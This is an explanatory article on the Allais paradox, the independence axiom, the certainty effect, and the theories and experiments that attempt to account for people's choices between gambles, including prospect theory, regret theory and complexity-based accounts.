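# The Allais paradox, the certainty effect and how people weigh small probabilities of catastrophe

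## The two Allais choices and the axiom they violate

The Allais paradox is a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. The French economist Maurice Allais devised it in 1952 and published it in 1953. It is now one of the best-known problems in decision theory, the study of how people choose, and should choose, when the outcome is uncertain.

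Allais (1953), in *Le Comportement de l'Homme Rationnel devant le Risque*, set out two choices, with the amounts in French francs.

| | Option | What it pays |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | 100 million for certain |
| | B | 500 million with probability 0.10, 100 million with probability 0.89, nothing with probability 0.01 |
| Second choice | C | 100 million with probability 0.11, nothing with probability 0.89 |
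| | D | 500 million with probability 0.10, nothing with probability 0.90 |

These were life-changing sums. *A history of the Allais paradox* (Heukelom, 2014) puts 100 million francs at roughly $285,000 and 500 million at about $1.4 million, both in 1952 US dollars.

Many people take A in the first choice and D in the second. Leonard Savage, an American statistician and Allais's main opponent in the dispute, described the reasoning behind each choice in *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, first published in 1954). In the first, a large fortune is certain if they take A, and a chance at a very large one does not make up for even a small risk of ending up with nothing. In the second, the chances of winning are nearly the same, 11% against 10%, so they choose the much larger prize. Both reasons sound sensible, but nobody who maximises expected utility can act on both.

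People who choose A and then D show the Allais pattern. They take the safe option when it is certain and the riskier option when both are uncertain. The reverse pattern, B and then C, violates expected utility theory just as much but is usually less common. The other two combinations, A with C and B with D, are consistent with the theory.

### Why no utility function fits

In decision theory, a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. All four of Allais's options are lotteries, including A, which has one outcome with probability 1. The simplest way to rank lotteries is by their average payout. A averages 100 million francs and B 139 million, while C averages 11 million and D 50 million, so a person who cared only about averages would choose B and D.

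Few people think anyone is obliged to choose that way. Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that the value of a gamble depends on how much the money is worth to the person who receives it. The modern theory uses his idea by assigning each outcome a number, called its utility. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability, and a person who follows the theory picks the lottery with the highest expected utility. The theory doesn't specify what the utilities should be, so two people may rank the same lotteries differently without either making a mistake.

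That freedom makes the Allais pattern surprising, because no choice of utilities can produce it. Write u(100) for the utility of winning 100 million francs and u(500) for the utility of winning 500 million. The zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary, like the zero on a thermometer, so let u(0) = 0. Someone who prefers A to B then has

u(100) > 0.10 × u(500) + 0.89 × u(100).

Subtracting 0.89 × u(100) from both sides leaves

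0.11 × u(100) > 0.10 × u(500), so u(500)/u(100) < 1.1.

Someone who prefers D to C has

0.10 × u(500) > 0.11 × u(100), so u(500)/u(100) > 1.1.

To choose A, a person must think 500 million is less than 10% better than 100 million, but to choose D, the same person must think it is more than 10% better, and the ratio cannot be both below and above 1.1.

A natural first guess is that the pattern comes from the diminishing value of money. The first 100 million francs changes a life, and the next 400 million changes it much less. But the theory already has room for this. Savage describes a person with diminishing marginal utility as someone whose utility curve flattens as wealth grows. Such a person turns down every fair bet and will pay extra for insurance. The flatter the curve becomes, the closer u(500)/u(100) falls towards 1, and the choices change accordingly. Four possible curves, with x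 as the winnings in millions of francs, give these results:

| Utility of the winnings | u(500)/u(100) | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| x, so that every franc counts the same | 5.00 | B | D |
| Square root of x | 2.24 | B | D |
| Logarithm of total wealth, for someone who already owns 10 million | 1.64 | B | D |
| 1 − e^(−x/40), which levels off early | 1.09 | A | C |

A curve that flattens enough to make A better than B also makes C better than D. Both preferences switch at 1.1, so no curve can produce the Allais pattern. Ordinary amounts of curvature are far from the switching point. Bernoulli suggested a logarithmic curve, and Savage knew of no better rule of thumb for the typical person, at least over moderate ranges of wealth. Someone with logarithmic utility would have to own as little as about ten francs, some three US cents at the time, for A to be as good as B.

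Economists often show this conflict on a graph, with the probability of winning nothing on the horizontal axis and the probability of winning 500 million on the vertical axis. A is at (0, 0), B at (0.01, 0.10), C at (0.89, 0) and D at (0.90, 0.10). Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko point out in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* that the line from A to B is parallel to the line from C to D and has the same length. For an expected utility maximiser, sets of equally good lotteries form parallel straight lines across the whole graph. If their slope favours A over B, it must also favour C over D. To produce the Allais pattern, the lines of equally good lotteries would have to be steeper near A than near C and D.

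### The independence axiom

Expected utility would be easy to give up if it were only a formula. Its standing among economists came largely from the 1947 edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, in which the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern derived it from a few conditions on preferences. Later writers tidied the conditions up. In a version that Savage published with the economist Milton Friedman in 1952, there are three:

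- Preferences form an ordering. The person can compare any two lotteries, and someone who likes one lottery at least as much as a second, and the second at least as much as a third, likes the first at least as much as the third.
- Preferences are continuous, which roughly means that very small changes in probability do not produce sudden jumps in how good a lottery is.
- Preferences satisfy the independence axiom.

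A person's preferences meet all three if and only if the person behaves as though maximising expected utility for some utility function. So a person who chooses A and D must violate at least one of the three.

Under the independence axiom, mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery in the same proportion must not change which one you prefer. Formally, for any lotteries p, q and r and any number α between 0 and 1, you weakly prefer p to q (you like it at least as much) exactly when you weakly prefer "p with probability α, otherwise r" to "q with probability α, otherwise r". The economist Paul Samuelson gave an intuitive defence in 1952. You get r with probability 1 − α whichever mixture you pick, so that possibility gives you no reason to favour either one. Your choice then depends only on whether you would rather have p or q.

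To see how Allais's gambles bear on this axiom in particular, it helps to introduce one more lottery, as Mongin, in *The Allais paradox*, does. Call it L: it pays 500 million with probability 10/11 and nothing with probability 1/11. An 11% chance of playing L is a 10% chance of 500 million together with a 1% chance of nothing, since 0.11 × 10/11 = 0.10 and 0.11 × 1/11 = 0.01. All four options can then take the same form:

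| Option | With probability 0.11 | With probability 0.89 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 million | 100 million |
| B | L | 100 million |
| C | 100 million | nothing |
| D | L | nothing |

Here α is 0.11, and the third lottery, r, is 100 million for certain in the first choice and nothing in the second. Under the independence axiom, r should not affect either choice, so both depend only on whether the person prefers 100 million or L. Someone who prefers the 100 million should take A and C, and someone who prefers L should take B and D.

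The rewriting assumes that an 11% chance of playing L is equivalent to a single lottery with the same final odds, which Mongin calls the principle of compound lotteries. Real people may not see the two as equivalent. A person who chooses A and D might be rejecting that principle, the independence axiom, or both, and the choices alone don't show which. Most decision theorists have blamed independence, partly because alternatives to expected utility are easier to develop mathematically if the compound principle is kept.

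### One hundred tickets

Savage preferred to lay the gambles out as a draw from 100 numbered tickets, each equally likely to win. With Allais's amounts in place of Savage's dollars, and all figures in millions of francs, the layout is:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

The last column covers 89 tickets. In the first choice those tickets pay 100 million whether you take A or B, and in the second they pay nothing whether you take C or D. Without that column, A is identical to C, and B is identical to D. In both choices, you are deciding whether to give up 100 million on ticket 1 for an extra 400 million on each of tickets 2 to 11.

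Under Savage's sure-thing principle, which lets you cover the column, states of the world in which two options give the same result should not affect the choice between them. Savage introduced it with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property just before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy without waiting to find out. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, object that the story illustrates a simpler idea, because the businessman compares only two acts while the principle links two separate pairs of acts. Their own example is a race between three horses. Suppose you prefer a bet that pays $100 if the first horse wins to one that pays $100 if the second horse wins. If both bets are changed to also pay $100 if the third horse wins, your preference should stay the same, because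 the added payoff is the same for both.

The sure-thing principle and the independence axiom are closely related, and early writers, including Allais, often conflated them. Pawitan and Lee treat the two as equivalent where the probabilities are known. Mongin denies this, and he has the better case. The independence axiom is about probabilities, whereas the sure-thing principle is about which outcome occurs in which state of the world, and the same probabilities fit many arrangements of tickets. The economist Ole Hagen showed the consequence in 1972. If D's ten winning tickets are moved from numbers 2–11 to numbers 91–100, D is still a 10% chance of 500 million, but C and D now give the same result only on tickets 12–90, and removing those tickets no longer turns the second choice into a copy of the first. The sure-thing principle alone therefore no longer connects the two choices. The independence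 axiom and the algebra still do, because neither depends on which tickets win.

### The common consequence and common ratio effects

Between Allais's two choices, the outcome on 89 tickets changes from 100 million to nothing for both options, and people's preferences reverse. Decision theorists call this kind of reversal the common consequence effect, after the outcome that both options share.

That definition doesn't require any of the options to be certain. At a conference in Paris in May 1952, Georges Morlat, a French economic engineer, had already put forward a grim example in which no option was certain. The figures are the probabilities of each outcome.

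| | Guillotine | 1,000 francs | 2,000 francs | 1,000,000 francs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safer option | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0 |
| First choice, riskier option | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Second choice, safer option | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Second choice, riskier option | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

In each choice, both options share a 0.48 probability of the same outcome, which is 1,000 francs in the first choice and the guillotine in the second. The riskier option in both choices adds one percentage point to the risk of death and offers a 50% chance of a million francs. Morlat reported that many of the people he asked took the safer option first and the riskier option second, because a 49% and a 50% risk of death seemed very similar to them. He did not think this unreasonable. Mongin notes that a 1% risk of death is close enough to safety to recall the appeal of a sure thing,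 even though no option here guarantees anything.

Allais's 1953 article had a second kind of counterexample, in which the probabilities of winning shrink by the same factor. The version most people now encounter is from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's *Prospect Theory* (1979). They gave 95 people two hypothetical choices, with the amounts in Israeli pounds.

| | Option | Share choosing it |
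|---|---|---|
| First choice | 3,000 for certain | 80% |
| | 4,000 with probability 0.80 | 20% |
| Second choice | 3,000 with probability 0.25 | 35% |
| | 4,000 with probability 0.20 | 65% |

The second choice is the first with both winning probabilities divided by four. A reversal of preference under this kind of scaling is called the common ratio effect, and it also contradicts expected utility. With u(0) = 0 again, preferring the certain 3,000 means that u(3,000) is more than 0.8 × u(4,000). Preferring the 20% chance of 4,000 to the 25% chance of 3,000 means that 0.25 × u(3,000) is less than 0.20 × u(4,000), so u(3,000) is less than 0.8 × u(4,000). The reversal violates the independence axiom because each option in the second choice is the matching option from the first, mixed with a 75% chance of nothing. Since 80% of the respondents chose the certain 3,000 and 65% chose the 20% chance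 of 4,000, at least 45% must have made both choices.

Allais's gambles and the Kahneman and Tversky pair also both include a certain option in the first choice. Many people refuse Allais's option B, which lowers the chance of winning something from 100% to 99%, but readily accept a drop from 11% to 10% in the second choice. In the Kahneman and Tversky pair, cutting the chance of winning by a fifth deters most people when it falls from 100% to 80%, but far fewer when it falls from 25% to 20%. The certainty effect, as Kahneman and Tversky called it, is the tendency to give a certain outcome more weight, relative to a nearly certain one, than the difference in probability warrants.

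The certainty effect is persuasive as an account of what people are doing, but, as Mongin stresses, it is vaguer than the common consequence and common ratio effects. Those two have exact definitions, which let an experimenter vary one number at a time, while the certainty effect has stayed close to the intuition it started from. It also cannot explain every violation. Kenneth MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson, who introduced the names "common consequence" and "common ratio" in 1979, still found violations when they replaced the certain option with suitable uncertain ones.

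### What Allais wanted to show

The setting for Allais's gambles was the Paris conference on risk at which Morlat spoke, hosted by the CNRS, the French national research centre, from 12 to 17 May 1952. Savage and Samuelson led the defenders of expected utility, most of whom were American. Three Frenchmen, Allais, Morlat and Pierre Massé, opposed them. Mongin, who studied the proceedings in detail, found that the two camps hardly disagreed about how people actually behave. Samuelson told the meeting that the hypothesis was "rather insignificant" for explaining real people's behaviour, and that he would defend it as a standard for choosing well. Savage made only modest claims for its accuracy as a description, and only Friedman made a sustained empirical case for it. The camps disagreed about whether a rational person should maximise expected utility. Allais insisted that "the problem lies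 here and nowhere else", and he designed his gambles to address that question rather than to catch people making mistakes.

Allais did not think rationality required people to follow expected utility. He thought rationality under risk required only three things: a consistent ordering of the options, the use of objective probabilities where they exist, and a refusal to choose a lottery when another offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of winnings and a better chance of reaching some. Expected utility does not follow from those three. An opponent could reply that Allais had picked a definition to suit himself, and Mongin suggests that the gambles were meant to answer this objection. If careful people who understood probability chose A and D, and stood by those choices, then the theory had left something out. Allais thought a very prudent person had good reason to choose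 that way.

The paradox does not appear in the conference papers or discussions. Allais seems to have tried one or more such problems on Savage in conversation outside the conference sessions, and Savage gave answers that violated his own theory. Allais then worked on a long memoir over the summer and drew the 1953 article from it. Because the memoir was published in the same volume as the proceedings, many later writers, including Pawitan and Lee, say he presented the paradox at the conference.

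For two decades the gambles were mostly a curiosity for theorists. Several experimenters who studied them in the late 1960s and the 1970s were still interested in Allais's question, and they showed people arguments for and against their choices to see which choices held up on reflection. In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky left out that test and used the paradox only as evidence that expected utility theory misdescribes behaviour. Their reading became the usual one and helped push economists towards new theories that could accommodate the choice of A and D.

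## Theories that account for the choices

In the best known of the new theories, *Prospect theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979), every outcome still has a utility, but people multiply it by a decision weight instead of the probability. The decision weight is a number for how much the outcome counts in the choice. Someone can know that a chance is 1% and still choose as though it were larger. Probability weighting is the function, w(p), that turns a stated probability into the weight it appears to carry.

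### The weighting function

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated the weights from the choices of 25 graduate students who had no special training in decision theory. On a typical trial a computer showed a lottery, such as a 25% chance of $150 and a 75% chance of $50, next to seven sure amounts, and the student chose between the lottery and each amount. A second, finer list then narrowed down the lottery's certainty equivalent, which is the sure amount the person finds exactly as good as the lottery. Tversky and Kahneman fitted this curve to the answers:

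w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

The parameter g controls how much the curve bends. At g = 1 it is a straight line, w(p) = p, and the formula reduces to expected utility. The median estimate was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With g = 0.61 the weights are:

| Probability | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.055 | 0.186 | 0.195 | 0.34 | 0.421 | 0.712 | 0.912 | 1 |

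The curve relating decision weights to probabilities is an inverse S, steep near 0 and 1 and flatter in between. People overweight probabilities below about 0.34 and underweight larger ones. Tversky and Kahneman explain the shape by diminishing sensitivity. People use impossibility and certainty as reference points, and a change in probability matters less to them the further it is from either. An increase from 0.9 to 1 therefore feels larger than one from 0.6 to 0.7.

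In Allais's gambles, the certainty effect is the difference in weight added by two one-percentage-point increases in probability. Moving from 0.99 to 1 adds 0.088 to the weight, while moving from 0.10 to 0.11 adds 0.009, about a tenth as much.

The weight of 0.912 is uncertain because Tversky and Kahneman recommend their formula for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95. Their students' median certainty equivalent for a 99% chance of $200 was $188, which suggests a weight nearer 0.95. The step from 0.99 to 1 would then be worth about 0.05, still several times the step from 0.10 to 0.11.

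The same curve produces what Tversky and Kahneman call the fourfold pattern. People tend to be risk-averse about likely gains and risk-seeking about unlikely ones, so they will accept less than $90 for a 90% chance of $100 but want more than $10 to give up a 10% chance of $100. With losses, they tend to be risk-seeking when the loss is likely and risk-averse when it is unlikely. Of the 25 students, 22 showed the full pattern.

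### Ranking the outcomes

The 1979 theory weighted each outcome's probability separately, so it could rank a worse lottery above a better one. For example, one lottery gives a 10% chance of 100, and another gives a 5% chance of 100 and a 5% chance of 99. Nobody should want the second, which is the same except that half the winning tickets pay slightly less. But w(0.05) is 0.132, so the two 5% chances together get a weight of 0.263, against 0.186 for the single 10% chance, and the theory assigns the second lottery the higher value. Economists say the first lottery dominates the second, and few of them will accept a theory in which people knowingly choose a dominated option. Kahneman and Tversky first answered that people spot dominated options and discard them before weighing anything.

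The Australian economist John Quiggin found a neater solution in 1982, and Tversky and Kahneman adopted it ten years later. Rank the outcomes from best to worst, and apply w to the chance of doing at least that well, not to the chance of each outcome alone. An outcome's weight is then the amount by which it raises the total. For outcomes x₁ (the best) down to xₙ (the worst), with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the value of the lottery is

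w(p₁) × u(x₁) + [w(p₁ + p₂) − w(p₁)] × u(x₂) + … + [1 − w(p₁ + … + pₙ₋₁)] × u(xₙ).

This is the rank-dependent formula. For gains the weights always add up to 1, and splitting a prize into two slightly smaller ones can no longer raise a lottery's value. Tversky and Kahneman apply it separately to gains and losses, measured from the person's current position, and offer it purely as a description. (The philosopher Lara Buchak later defended a formula of this form as a standard for rational choice.)

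With u(0) = 0 again, Allais's four options are worth:

| Option | Rank-dependent value |
|---|---|
| A | u(100) |
| B | 0.1863 × u(500) + 0.7253 × u(100) |
| C | 0.1952 × u(100) |
| D | 0.1863 × u(500) |

The 0.7253 in B is w(0.99) − w(0.10). A beats B if 0.2747 × u(100) is more than 0.1863 × u(500), so u(500)/u(100) must be below about 1.47. D beats C if the ratio is above 0.1952/0.1863, or about 1.05. Anyone whose ratio lies between 1.05 and 1.47 will therefore choose A and then D. Under expected utility both limits equal 1.1, so no ratio produces both preferences. Some ratios do whenever w rises more from 0.99 to 1 than from 0.10 to 0.11.

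The range is still fairly narrow. Tversky and Kahneman's own estimate of how people value gains, x^0.88, gives a ratio of about 4.1, so a person with their median parameters would choose B and D. The square-root curve, at 2.24, is also well outside the range. Probability weighting makes the Allais pattern possible, but in Allais's own gambles the pattern appears only if the utility curve also flattens a lot between 100 and 500 million francs. That much flattening is plausible for sums of this size, and an exponent estimated from stakes of $400 or less is little guide to them. With probability weighting, someone with logarithmic utility would take A if they owned less than about 3.7 million francs (roughly $10,500 in 1952), compared with about ten francs under expected utility.

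Probability weighting alone can explain the reversal in Kahneman and Tversky's own pair of choices, where people tend to prefer 3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000, but a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The weights for 0.80, 0.25 and 0.20 are 0.607, 0.291 and 0.261, so the reversal occurs whenever 4,000 is worth between about 1.11 and 1.65 times as much as 3,000. That range includes the ratio of 1.33 for a person who values every pound equally.

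The curve is also steep near zero, so it implies reversals in choices where nothing is certain. In an example Tversky and Kahneman cite from Drazen Prelec, most respondents preferred a 2% chance of $20,000 to a 1% chance of $30,000. When both options also included a 32% chance of $20,000, most switched to the one with the $30,000 prize. The extra percentage point counted for more between 1% and 2% than between 33% and 34%, which a special liking for certainty can't explain.

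### Regret and disappointment

David Bell and, independently, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed regret theory in 1982. The theory uses the probabilities unchanged, but assumes that people care about both what they get and what they would have got from the option they turned down. If you take B and win nothing, you know you gave up a certain 100 million francs, whereas if you take D and win nothing, you would probably have won nothing with C either.

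Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, show how Bell's version produces the reversal in Kahneman and Tversky's pair. A person who gets y when the other option would have paid z values the result at y + f(y − z), where f(r) = 1 − e^(−λr). Missing out makes f strongly negative, while coming out ahead adds at most 1. Suppose λ is 0.003 and the two lotteries are separate draws. The 80% chance of 4,000 has an average payout of 3,200, but regret over the 20% chance of getting nothing instead of a sure 3,000 cuts its value to about 1,580. The sure 3,000 keeps a value of about 2,985, so the person chooses it. In the scaled-down choice, someone who picks the 25% chance of 3,000 has a 15% chance of winning nothing while the other lottery pays 4,000, and regret over that possibility lowers the option's value far below that of the other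 lottery. The calculation works only if regret is extreme. At this λ, missing out on 4,000 hurts about 20 times as much as missing out on 3,000.

An older worry about regret theory is that it permits cycles, in which a person prefers one option to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first. Koch and colleagues address this by defining an outcome as what you received together with what each alternative would have paid. Getting nothing after refusing a sure 3,000 is then a different outcome from getting nothing after refusing a long shot. Preferences over these richer outcomes can satisfy all the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, including independence, and still match the choices people make. Cycles can return if one looks only at the money and lets the comparison depend on which options are on offer. This result is about consistency, so it can't show that regret drives people's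 choices.

There is a good test of that. In regret theory, a state of the world in which both options pay the same causes no regret and has no effect on the choice. So if both lotteries depend on the same draw, as in Savage's layout of 100 tickets, the Allais pattern should vanish. Tversky and Kahneman gave 156 money managers two choices that depended on how much the Dow Jones share index changed between one day's close and the next:

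| | Option | Change below 30 | 30 to 35 | Above 35 | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | Safe | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 | 68% |
| | Risky | $25,000 | $0 | $75,000 | 32% |
| Second choice | Safer | $0 | $25,000 | $25,000 | 23% |
| | Riskier | $0 | $0 | $75,000 | 77% |

The two choices differ only in the column for changes below 30, and within each choice that column is the same for both options. Yet 53% of the managers showed the Allais pattern, taking the safe option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second. The percentages imply that only about 8% did the reverse. In a similar test based on the result of a football game, 46% of 98 Stanford students showed the Allais pattern and about 16% the reverse. Regret can't be the main cause here, though it may add to the effect in other settings.

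Disappointment is harder to rule out. People feel it when an outcome is worse than they expected from the same lottery. B gives you a 99% chance of a fortune, so winning nothing would be a big disappointment. Winning nothing in D would hurt less because you had little chance of winning. Since the person considers each lottery separately, it doesn't matter how the tickets line up, so the Dow Jones result doesn't count against this explanation.

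The economist Faruk Gul published a version in 1991 that gives extra weight to results below the lottery's certainty equivalent. If they count three times as much as results above it, the Allais pattern appears when u(500)/u(100) is between about 1.11 and 1.30. In Gul's theory, if two lotteries are equally good, tossing a coin to decide which one to play must be just as good as either. The lines of equal value on the graph of lotteries are therefore straight, though not parallel, whereas probability weighting makes them curve. Tversky and Kahneman report that experiments find curved lines, bending one way in one part of the graph and the other way in another, which favours probability weighting over Gul's version. This evidence doesn't count against other disappointment theories, because they don't require straight lines.

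### Similar chances and cautious valuations

People may not weigh probabilities and prizes so carefully. In 1988 Ariel Rubinstein built a theory on Savage's explanation for choosing D, that 10% and 11% are nearly the same. In his theory, people compare the probabilities and prizes of two lotteries separately, and if either is similar, they ignore it and choose by the other. Certainty and a 99% chance are also only one percentage point apart, but a person may see them as different in kind.

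People who judge lotteries by similarity compare them with each other and need not give each one a single value, so their choices can go round in circles. If each lottery in a series has a slightly smaller chance of winning and a slightly bigger prize than the one before, someone who ignores small differences in probability will prefer each lottery to the one before it. But offered only the first and the last, the same person may well choose the first. Probability weighting rules this out because it gives each lottery one value. In 1969, Tversky found such cycles in a small group of people he had selected because they seemed prone to them. Similarity probably plays some part in the second Allais choice, but it doesn't explain why certainty is special.

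Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, David Dillenberger and Pietro Ortoleva start from the special status of certainty in *Cautious Expected Utility and the Certainty Effect* (2015). They suppose that a person is unsure how to value money and so considers several utility curves. The person works out a lottery's certainty equivalent under each curve and values the lottery at the lowest. A sure amount has the same certainty equivalent under every curve, so this caution does not lower its value.

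Two of the curves from the earlier comparison are enough to produce the Allais pattern, although neither can do it alone. In millions of francs:

| Option | Certainty equivalent with the square root of x | With 1 − e^(−x/40) | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 124.0 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| C | 1.2 | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| D | 5.0 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

A narrowly beats B and D easily beats C. The theory doesn't distort the probabilities at all.

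Cautious expected utility also rules out the reverse pattern, choosing B and C. If B's lowest valuation is above 100 million, B beats the sure 100 million under every curve. D then beats C under every curve too, so the cautious person must prefer D. A few people might choose B and C by mistake, but if people regularly did so more often than mistakes could explain, that would count against the theory. Coin tosses can also distinguish the theory from probability weighting. For a cautious expected utility maximiser, tossing a coin to decide between two equally good lotteries is never worse than playing one of them. Under inverse-S weighting it sometimes is, because the lines of equal value bend both ways.

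### Noise and complexity

All of these theories explain the Allais pattern by what people want, or at least by what they would feel. But people may instead choose this way because working out what a lottery is worth is hard and they do it badly. If so, a curved weighting function might mostly reflect their errors rather than their attitude to risk.

Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, build on models in which a person has only a noisy idea of the right answer and so leans towards some middling default. The average answer is then

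λ × (the right answer) + (1 − λ) × (the default),

where λ is lower when the problem is harder. Take a person with no aversion to risk, a default of half the prize and λ = 0.7. This person values a 10% chance at 22% of the prize and a 90% chance at 78%, much as someone with inverse-S weights would. Psychologists call such a muted response probability insensitivity. A straight line like this has no extra steepness near 1, so it explains the choice of A only if a sure amount escapes the noise. That is a reasonable assumption, since there is nothing to work out. The 99% chance is then worth 84% of the prize and the certain one 100%, while going from 10% to 11% adds less than one percentage point. Enke and Graeber also found that people were less unsure of themselves when the probability was close to 0 or 1, which helps explain why the measured curve is steeper there.

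Enke and Graeber's main experiment on risk had 500 online participants. Each stated a certainty equivalent for six lotteries, which paid between $15 and $25 with a probability from 1% to 99%. After each one, they said how certain they were that the lottery was really worth within 50 cents of that amount to them. People expressed some doubt in more than 80% of decisions, and the more they doubted, the less their valuations responded to the probability. When they expressed no doubt, the median valuation showed essentially no probability weighting. Valuations became even less sensitive to probability when Enke and Graeber wrote the probabilities as algebraic expressions and, in a separate experiment with 700 people, when they turned the lotteries into two-stage gambles. Neither change would be expected if people applied a fixed weighting function.

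In *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (2024), the economist Ryan Oprea compared lotteries with versions that carried no risk. Participants saw 100 boxes, of which, for example, 90 held $25 and 10 were empty. In the lottery version, they received the contents of one box picked at random. In the "mirror" version, they received the average of all the boxes, in this case $22.50. Because the mirror involves no risk, valuing it at any other amount is a mistake.

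The study had 673 participants, 184 of them in the main version, and they valued mirrors and lotteries almost identically. The fourfold pattern was 97% as strong for mirrors as for lotteries. People who strayed further from the average payout in one task tended to do so in the other, with a correlation of 0.68, and only 14% showed the classic pattern for lotteries but not for mirrors. Using 4 boxes instead of 100, which made the sums easier, changed little. With students and stakes five times as high, the pattern weakened in both tasks, and was 82% as strong for mirrors as for lotteries. Oprea concluded that much of what economists had taken for attitudes to risk is a response to complexity.

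Participants may have mistaken the mirrors for lotteries. Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed the data in 2025, and Simonsohn summarised their findings on the blog Data Colada. Three-quarters of the participants had made at least one error on the comprehension questions. Among the rest, the median valuation of a mirror was its true value, while the median valuations of lotteries still followed prospect theory. About 21% of Oprea's participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. Simonsohn also pointed out that careless answers can resemble the fourfold pattern, because someone who picks amounts at random will, on average, overvalue a 10% chance of $25 and undervalue a 90% chance. *New Comment on Oprea (2024)* (Sohn, 2025) reports a similar problem with the valuation method.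 It found that 55% of subjects put a lower value on 90 boxes of $25 than on 10, and that most of the mirror anomalies came from these subjects.

Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answered that the questions were meant to teach participants the rules, and that errors fell sharply as participants went along. Even among participants with no errors, the mean valuations of mirrors showed the fourfold pattern, about three-quarters of the deviations ran in the direction prospect theory predicts, and the correlation between mirrors and lotteries remained strong. This is a fair defence against the charge that the results depended entirely on confused participants, but it is less convincing against the charge of carelessness, because an answer for a 10% chance of $25 has much more room to be too high than too low, and someone who rushes through one set of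 tasks will probably rush through the other.

Clearer instructions seem to help a lot. According to a summary by Wu (2025), one of Oprea's critics, over 90% of subjects in a replication by Li, Liu, Niu and Wang valued mirrors correctly when the experimenters read the instructions aloud, compared with 61% when they did not.

Peter Wakker, a specialist in prospect theory, accepts Oprea's basic finding but disputes its implications. Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, notes that Kahneman and Tversky never presented their weights as rational, but derived them from general habits of perception that also affect how people judge brightness or temperature. He argues that finding the same pattern without risk therefore supports their theory. On this view, complexity helps explain probability weighting but doesn't replace it. Wakker is right about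 the history, and Oprea has said that he isn't rejecting prospect theory as a description. The remaining dispute is over how much of the pattern would survive if people fully understood what they were choosing.

Most of these experiments asked people to price one lottery at a time, whereas Allais asked people to choose between lotteries. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, tested the common ratio effect itself in experiments with more than 4,000 subjects. They compared risky choices with risk-free versions and checked whether each person had understood each task. In some treatments they also stressed that the risk-free tasks involved no risk. Addressing confusion in either way left the common ratio effect strong in the risky choices but made it much weaker in the risk-free ones. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that complexity alone produces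 the effect.

Bernheim and colleagues also question whether low confidence is a sign of error. Their subjects often reported it because they weren't sure the gamble would pay off, or because the two options seemed about equally good. If low confidence did indicate mistakes, the people in their data who were mistaken would be those who did not show the common ratio effect. But their check for misunderstanding missed a substantial share of the bad choices in the risk-free tasks, where the right answer is known, and it may well have missed some in the risky tasks too.

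## How often the pattern appears in experiments

Economists developed probability weighting and rival theories believing that the Allais pattern was a dependable fact about how people choose. Blavatskyy and colleagues tested that belief by pooling and reanalysing data from earlier experiments, and concluded that the pattern is fragile. In some designs more than half of the participants show it, in others hardly anyone violates expected utility, and in others the reverse pattern is the more common violation.

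### Eighty-three experiments

A search of Scopus, a database of academic articles, in October 2017 returned 165 articles, most of them purely theoretical. Twenty-two had new data on Allais's original kind of problem, and their references led to another 11. Usable data were found for 30 of these 33. The authors' version of the paper covers 83 experiments from those 30 studies, with 9,152 observations, each of them one person's pair of choices. Other versions give 81 experiments and 29 studies, probably because two experiments from Uganda appeared in two articles and the authors' version lists them twice, with identical results. In every experiment the first choice includes a sure prize and the worst outcome is nothing, so the data concern the common consequence effect, not the common ratio effect.

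Someone who tossed a coin for each choice would violate expected utility half the time, so frequent violations alone do not show a systematic pattern. But coin tosses would produce the Allais pattern (A, then D) and the reverse pattern (B, then C) equally often. Blavatskyy and colleagues therefore count the violations and also check which kind is more common, using a test that the economist John Conlisk devised in 1989. At the 5% level, the Allais pattern is significantly more common than the reverse in 38 of the 83 experiments and significantly less common in 17. The other 28 show no significant difference.

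Pooling the observations by type of payment gives these rounded shares:

| Payment | Observations | Consistent with expected utility | Allais pattern | Reverse pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | 4,112 | 59% | 31% | 10% |
| Real | 5,040 | 65% | 16% | 20% |

Real money seems to make the Allais pattern disappear, but the experiments that paid out also differed in other ways. Their prizes were much smaller, and many of them used different probabilities. Blavatskyy and colleagues separated these influences with a regression, which estimates the effect of each design feature while holding the others fixed:

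| Change in the design | Estimated change in the share showing the Allais pattern |
|---|---|
| Plain probabilities, not stages or frequencies | +13.5 percentage points |
| Doubling hypothetical prizes | +1.3 points |
| Doubling real prizes | +3.2 points |
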